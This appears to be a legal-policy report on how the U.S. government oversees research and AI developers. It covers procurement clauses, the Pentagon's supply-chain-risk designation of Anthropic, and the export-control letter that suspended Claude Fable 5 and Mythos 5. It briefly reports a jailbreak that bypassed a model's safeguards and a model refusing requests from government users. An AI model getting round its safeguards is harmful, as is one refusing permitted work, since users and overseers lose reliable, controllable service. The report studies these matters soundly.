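A head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania was punished under both the funding rules and the statute. In 1984 activists took videotapes that showed its researchers mocking injured baboons. The following year HHS suspended the laboratory's funding, which stopped the experiments, while USDA settled for a fine of a few thousand dollars. But USDA's penalties can be decisive against a private company. Santa Cruz Biotechnology, which used goats and rabbits to make antibodies, kept more than 800 goats at a site it had not disclosed to inspectors. In 2016 it agreed to pay $3.5 million and lost its licence to deal in animals.

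### Recombinant DNA and the statute that never passed

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the risks. They feared, among other things, that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes for drug resistance or cancer and spread. In February 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on the outline of a safety system, which NIH turned into binding terms for its grantees in June 1976.

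The NIH Guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment. The riskier permitted experiments also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Other federal agencies adopted the same terms, but companies did not have to follow them. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA work and recommended a new law.

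Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate the research everywhere, while letting cities and states set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to give the power to the federal health department and override most local rules. Either bill would have applied to companies. Many biologists who had supported the NIH Guidelines lobbied against a statute because they feared Congress would write into law an estimate of the danger that might prove too high.

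New evidence helped the opponents of legislation. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn. A narrower House bill, which would have temporarily extended the NIH Guidelines to everyone, failed in 1978.

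Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted faster. When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA experiments in 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings and the city council asked for a halt to such work. The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, who questioned scientists on both sides for several months and recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards. The resulting ordinance of February 1977 made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the research. Violators faced daily fines and possible closure. New York and Maryland soon passed laws of their own.

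The ordinance didn't keep companies away. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, opened a laboratory in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. This counts against the fear that one city's binding rules would drive the work elsewhere, though it doesn't show that regulation helped, because the chief attraction was Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

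### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

In January 1980 NIH added a procedure for companies that wanted to comply voluntarily. A firm could set up a biosafety committee, submit its plans and ask NIH to approve large-scale production, and NIH promised to protect its trade secrets. The companies that took part included Eli Lilly and Genentech, which were developing bacteria that made human insulin. No recombinant DNA experiment is known to have caused an outbreak or a serious public injury in those years.

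On one reading, voluntary compliance was enough. Companies got safety advice from the best-informed scientists in the field, and NIH could change the rules as knowledge improved, without waiting for legislators. NIH eased the rules substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no federal review. A statute with fixed categories might have burdened harmless work for years.

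On the other hand, the arrangement was never properly tested. The risk turned out to be much smaller than scientists had feared, so a careless firm would probably have harmed nobody. Compliance also became easier each time NIH relaxed the rules. Nobody inspected the companies, so the lack of known violations is weak evidence that they complied. Even at universities, violations usually came to light by chance or through journalists. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, turned out to have used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

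Companies had their own reasons to want NIH's approval. It reassured local officials and investors, and it would have helped a firm defend itself in court after an accident. Many of their scientific partners worked at universities and could lose grants for breaking the rules. NIH imposed that penalty on Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals. By following the rules, companies also weakened the case for a statute. A company that hoped to sell insulin needed FDA's permission in any case.

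The second reading fits the evidence better, especially because voluntary review proved insufficient once companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a Californian firm, injected bacteria it had developed to protect crops from frost into trees on its roof in Oakland before the Environmental Protection Agency had authorised outdoor tests. In 1986 the agency fined the firm $20,000 under a pesticide statute that happened to cover the product; the fine was later reduced to $13,000. That June, the White House set out a general policy of regulating biotechnology products through existing laws. No general federal statute on recombinant DNA yet covered purely private laboratory work.

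### How far the three fields can be compared

In two of the three fields, statutes covered privately funded research, but only for the products or species legislators chose. The funding rules covered a wider range of research at fewer institutions. Replacing a funding condition with a statute could therefore remove some research from coverage while adding other research. For example, mice in NIH-funded studies would lose coverage if only the Animal Welfare Act remained.

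It is harder to say which kind of rule protects people or animals better. Most universities work under both kinds at once, often through the same committee, so good conduct there could come from either. The funding rules for research on people and animals also rest on direct orders from Congress, which makes them stronger than a condition an agency devised on its own. FDA's advantage in inspections reflects its budget and staff as well as its legal powers, and an agency with a statute but no inspectors might achieve less than OHRP does. FDA also controls access to a market that drug companies need, which gives it much more influence over them than a licensing body that could only issue fines would have.

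Inspection counts don't directly measure safety, either. GAO found that neither OHRP nor FDA had assessed how well review boards protect the people in studies, partly because no one has a validated way to measure it. The agencies have since consulted experts on possible measures, but had not adopted any as of GAO's latest update.

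## Procurement terms and the private AI developer

The FDA can make demands of drug companies because they need its permission to sell their drugs. AI developers need no such permission, but they may want to sell to federal agencies, which can set conditions as customers. A company that has never applied for a grant takes on procurement terms when it signs a federal contract or supplies a federal contractor.

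### From the solicitation to the end of the contract

Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot for its staff and issues a solicitation, which describes the purchase and lists the clauses the seller must accept. Many of these clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing, and agencies add their own. A company that bids offers to be bound by all of them. But when an agency buys ordinary commercial software, it usually accepts the seller's standard licence as far as federal law allows. An AI developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models, can therefore become part of a federal contract.

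The developer often has no contract with the government. The agency buys from a cloud company or a reseller, and a flow-down clause requires that prime contractor to include the same duties in its subcontracts. The agency then normally has to enforce those duties through the prime contractor. For example, the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models, through partners' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

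If the seller breaks a term, the agency can withhold payment, demand a correction or terminate the contract for default. It can also end almost any contract for its own convenience, without alleging a breach, if it pays for the work already done. The False Claims Act applies to contract invoices as well as grant claims. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it had not met cybersecurity terms in its defence and NASA contracts. Officials can also debar a seller for serious misconduct, as they can a grant recipient.

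### Terms about the product and terms about the research

Most procurement terms on AI concern the product. They specify what the model must do, where the government's data may go and how well the system must resist intruders. Some older terms also apply to the seller's wider business. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must secure their own networks to a federal standard and report breaches within 72 hours, and their subcontractors must do the same. Since 2020 a statute has barred agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even if the companies use it only in work unrelated to the government.

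When an agency buys research, it can also dictate how the contractor does it. Defence contracts for studies on people require ethics review, and the July 2026 pathogen policy covers research contracts as well as grants. But agencies mostly buy access to AI models that companies have already trained with their own money. That training is not work under the contract, and no standard federal clause appears to require a developer to pass a safety review before it trains a model or uses one internally.

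An agency could try to use a procurement clause to require tests of an AI developer's models. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Later presidents used that freedom to set rules for contractors' whole workforces, but courts have sometimes objected. When President Biden required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts held that he had probably exceeded a procurement statute meant to make purchasing economical and efficient. One appeals court disagreed before the dispute became moot. An agency could easily defend testing the model it is buying as a way to purchase economically and efficiently. A clause covering every model the company trains would be much harder to defend unless Congress authorised it, as it did when it barred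 agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment.

### The budget office's memoranda and the GSA clause

The Office of Management and Budget set the current policy in three memoranda. Two of them, issued in April 2025, cover how agencies use AI and how they buy it. The first requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, before using them. Under the second, agencies must prevent vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Both memoranda protect the government's own operations and the people those operations affect, but they do not regulate what vendors build for other customers.

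The third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out an executive order against what the president calls "woke AI". It requires contracts for large language models to include two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain the vendor's usage policy and basic documentation of the model, and they may ask for more, including information about its training. A request for training information comes closer to a term about research, but it only requires the vendor to describe the training, not to get officials' approval before starting it.

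The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, put these ideas into a draft clause in March 2026. GSAR 552.239-7001 would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies and overridden conflicting terms in a commercial licence. The draft also restricted foreign AI and the use of government data for training. It made the contractor responsible for the companies behind the product, including a model developer that had no contract with GSA.

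The last duty would have been difficult for a reseller to meet, because a reseller cannot retrain someone else's model and may have little influence over its usage policy. It would have had to get the developer's agreement or stop offering the model. The developer could then have had to choose between changing its policy for the government and losing the sales.

GSA eased its terms in a revised version in June 2026. Neither draft binds a seller until GSA writes the clause into a contract, and sellers with existing contracts would normally have to accept a modification. At the Department of War, by contrast, Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered officials on 9 January 2026 to put the term "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

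### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

The department knew about Anthropic's usage limits from the start. The Northern District of California's order records that the military version of the policy allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without human control. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance under this policy after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

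That autumn, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

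Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, objected to a private company limiting lawful military decisions. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

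On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), some senators called the combination "incoherent and extreme", since one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity.

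Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. GSA, the Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off access within days.

### Two designations under two statutes

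On 3 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let officials exclude a supplier without the usual debarment process. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, and that Congress had written the laws with foreign adversaries in mind.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
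| What officials can restrict | Supplies for the department's national security systems | Information technology and related products in an agency's supply chain |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling on the merits | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

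Neither statute supported everything Hegseth had announced. In court, the Justice Department conceded that he had no statutory basis for forbidding all commercial activity with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, lists other concessions about the section 3252 designation. Defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor. The department could, however, forbid that use by other means.

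On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the president's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit assessed the immediate risks differently and, on 8 April, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, although the San Francisco injunction had restored the company's position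 in other respects.

### The August judgment for Anthropic

In her main ruling, on 27 August, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment (a win without a trial) on most of its claims. She found that the department had not shown a supply-chain risk of the kind section 3252 describes. She reasoned that the statute concerns covert attacks on a system, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not planning sabotage.

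The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, was that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. To replace a model, the company has to train and supply a new one, which the department and cloud providers test before approving it.

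The government shifted its argument to the risk that a future model would contain hidden faults. Judge Lin accepted that AI models are opaque, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The remaining difference was that the department said it no longer trusted Anthropic, because of the company's public criticism and its questions about military uses. The judge held that this did not make a supplier a potential saboteur.

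She also found procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures would not work, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated this conclusion in his papers but discussed no alternatives. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge treated this as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

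On the constitutional claims, the Northern District of California held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond before acting. But the judge rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering all agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not developed that argument sufficiently. She also entered judgment for some agencies that had played no part or had taken only interim steps. The department could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

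In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues against the judgment. He is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief for the department in the other case. He accepts that courts may review national security decisions, but argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty can arise even if the model contains no secret switch. An officer who isn't sure whether the contract allows an operation may hesitate, or may rely on a tool that the supplier later says is unavailable.

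### The September ruling for the department

That uncertainty was central to the D.C. Circuit's decision four weeks later. At the May argument, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had suggested that a model's unpredictability and the department's distrust of its maker might be enough, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September they ruled for the department, two votes to one.

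The majority opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), relies on three facts: Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, those restrictions had stopped the model from performing tasks government users requested, and the recent dispute about an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

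Judge Lin had considered much of the same history and found it weak. The refusals she examined happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions in the military policy. But alignment training, which makes a model follow its developer's intentions, is separate from the usage policy and can itself cause refusals, so the majority had some basis for worrying about how a model might behave, even if Anthropic could not interfere with it from outside.

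The statutory question depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority read the word broadly, holding that a supplier can manipulate a product without deceit or hostile intent. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson pointed out that on this reading a person "manipulates" a doorknob by turning it. She thought the surrounding words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limited the term to subversive acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant to address.

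The department had a better textual argument here than in San Francisco. Section 4713 does not require an "adversary", and "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert". The neighbouring phrase "extract data" does not necessarily imply malice either. Still, the broad reading is hard to limit, because every major commercial model has built-in refusals. If refusals can make a developer a supply-chain risk, officials could apply the label to almost any AI company whose terms they disliked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

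On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had apparently not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. It is unclear whether the government has appealed Judge Lin's August judgment. The section 4713 exclusion stands unless the full court intervenes.

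### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Both courts accept that the department may choose its suppliers. It could have let Anthropic's agreement expire, ended it for convenience or bought from a rival that accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic didn't claim a right to keep the work. The courts disagreed about whether the department could also exclude Anthropic from other contractors' defence work after Anthropic refused a term.

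The Supreme Court limited the government's freedom to choose contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas rubbish hauler said that a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from termination in retaliation for speech on public matters, although courts must weigh the government's interests as a customer. Anthropic therefore had to show that its speech, not only its refusal, had led to the exclusion.

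The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority, which noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. It acted only when he finally refused the term, so the majority concluded that the refusal caused the designation.

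Judge Lin began with the fact that Anthropic's restrictions had been in its military contracts for two years, during which the department had praised its work and renewed its trust in the company. Officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the disagreement became public, and they announced the penalties the day after Amodei's statement. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in a memorandum that its hostility in the press had increased the risk. The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. The judge took this as a concession that accepting the disputed term would not have spared the company the penalties.

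The refusal explains well enough why the department stopped wanting Claude, but much less about why Hegseth told every military supplier to end unrelated business with the company, or why the president extended the ban to agencies with no military role. The D.C. Circuit did not have to justify those measures, because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain. The courts therefore disagree partly because they were not reviewing the same measures.

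The remaining differences between the two rulings are a real conflict. The department made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations, yet one court found unconstitutional retaliation and the other found a contractual dispute. They also disagreed about fair procedure. Judge Lin thought Anthropic should have received the evidence and a chance to answer before the department acted. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

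The D.C. Circuit's rule changes what an AI developer risks by refusing a procurement term. Ordinarily, a company that rejects a clause loses that sale. If the refusal can also exclude the company from other firms' defence contracts, the buyer gains some of a regulator's power without Congress legislating on the subject. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect, far more than its $200 million agreement was worth.

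### Purchases that add safeguards and purchases that remove them

Federal buyers require developers to meet safety and security requirements. Anthropic went through a long security vetting to obtain classified work, and its models passed the government's most demanding reviews for unclassified cloud services. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate its intended uses, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

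This testing resembles research review more than anything else in the contracts, but it is triggered by deployment on the department's systems. A model that the company keeps for internal use or sells only to the public doesn't go through it. The testers also look for faults that would matter to the military, so a model could satisfy them and still help a member of the public make a pathogen.

In the dispute over Claude, by contrast, the department wanted fewer limits, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions before the talks failed. Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. It said the agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. A developer that insists on a restriction has to expect that the buyer can go to a competitor.

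Loosening a safeguard is sometimes justified. Disease-control officials may need answers about dangerous pathogens that a company sensibly withholds from the general public, and a military cyber unit has lawful uses for techniques that would be criminal for others to use. GSA's March draft was much less selective, since it would have overridden a vendor's discretionary refusals for every lawful government purpose, whether or not the model was reliable enough for the task.

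The government's bargaining power also depends on how much it wants the product, so a developer whose product agencies cannot easily replace has some room to keep its own terms. In April 2026, while the department was defending the designations in court, Anthropic offered government partners access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. White House officials discussed working with the company, and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

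## Older statutes and voluntary agreements applied to AI models

The government can try to control an AI developer without buying anything from it. Officials can look for authority in statutes Congress passed for other purposes, or ask the company to accept review voluntarily. In June 2026 the administration tried both within ten days.

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden relied on this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which made developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. The requirement initially applied to models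 trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Because training triggered this duty, it covered even unreleased models, regardless of who funded them. It gave Commerce information but no power to stop a training run or order a repair. Commerce proposed a rule on quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether a defence-production statute could support a reporting duty for commercial AI. Biden had relied on an existing statute to impose the duty without a vote in Congress, so Trump could also end it without one.

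### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second Trump administration turned to export law. Anthropic had just released its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when a researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

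*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He thought the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models had the same weakness. Commerce has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because a request to find a program's flaws is useful both to the engineer who maintains it and to someone planning to attack it.

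At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a notice from Commerce telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was much broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents.

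Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and breaking an export licence requirement can be a crime. Within hours, it switched the models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

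This outcome depended on Anthropic's inability to verify nationality. If the company had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost the model. Export law restricts who may receive an item, so it is a clumsy way to deal with a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, according to a letter from five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The two sides had negotiated in private, and in August the senators were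 still asking what criteria the government used to impose or lift such restrictions.

Testimony at a House hearing in July partly explains the speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own risk assessment, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce. One department could therefore assess a model, restrict it and decide when to lift the restriction.

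### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

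Neither section 4817 nor section 744.22 fits the letter well. Under section 4817, officials are supposed to identify the technology first, through an interagency process that includes public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler's testimony suggests that he had not, at least for these models. Section 744.22 concerns listed countries, but the licence requirement also covered Canadian programmers and British government testers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

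Both provisions also require an export or a similar transfer. The 2018 act defines an export mainly as shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A release happens when the person sees or receives the technology itself, for example by reading source code or a technical drawing.

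A Fable 5 customer sends a question to a server that runs the model and gets back an answer, without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

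Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Item controlled | Foreign persons affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Mostly staff who can handle the weights | Customers never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs | Users who receive information needed to make or use controlled items | The letter named no outputs and no such items |
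| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce had treated remote use of software as a service |

The model's weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology. A control on them would not have affected ordinary customers, though it could have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the fault that worried the government. Commerce also has some basis for controlling outputs, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But that would justify controlling only certain answers, and would not cover a Canadian lawyer's request to summarise a contract.

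The letter relied on access, the weakest theory. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export as long as they did not receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks that power. That is reasonable, although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims, and one chamber's vote doesn't change the meaning of a statute passed in 2018.

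Commerce's best reply would be that access to a model can gradually transfer the technology through distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The argument assumes that enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does.

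The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison from the export regulations. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is still not a deemed export. The possibility of laborious copying has not previously been enough to make it one. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends. A rule aimed at distillation would limit bulk use and screen suspicious accounts, and there would be little reason for it to stop one employee in Toronto from asking one question.

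Using other laws would also have caused problems. Commerce could have put models on its public list of controlled items. A Biden-era rule had briefly listed the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. The Treasury uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. But IEEPA protects trade in "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers, and sanctions normally target particular countries or people rather than all foreigners.

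### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, had built its software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June the company sued the government in Washington, asking the court to set the letter aside and calling the harm to its business "existential". It alleged that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export act and other laws, and that a model's answers were protected informational materials. Anthropic did not join the case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

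The models were back a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful. An agency that withdraws a restriction after eighteen days may well avoid a ruling every time, especially if the company it targets would rather negotiate than sue.

If the case had continued, the recent trend in the Supreme Court would have helped Legion in some ways. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently. Commerce had consistently held that remote access is not an export, and that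 was its view when Congress wrote the 2018 act.

The major questions doctrine also makes it harder to base new powers on older statutes. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. Judges are especially doubtful when an agency finds in an existing statute a sweeping new power that Congress has considered but not granted. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA did not let the president impose tariffs, rejecting the government's reliance on the statute's words about regulating imports. Three of the six justices in the majority invoked the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs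 statute.

Legion could have called the access theory a new power of this kind. Commerce had never before controlled access to an AI model, and the theory, if it held, would cover most cloud software with foreign users. But Congress wrote the 2018 act so that Commerce could act on emerging technologies, and an eighteen-day restriction on one company's models is much smaller than tariffs on most imports. Judges may also read security statutes generously, as the D.C. Circuit did in September when it upheld one of the Defense Department's supply-chain designations of Anthropic.

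Legion's larger problem was getting a court to apply ordinary review. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people challenge federal agencies, and Congress exempted export controls from that law's provisions on judicial review. A challenger therefore has to claim that the agency violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second kind of claim to cases in which an agency exceeds its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition, and warned that such claims rarely succeed.

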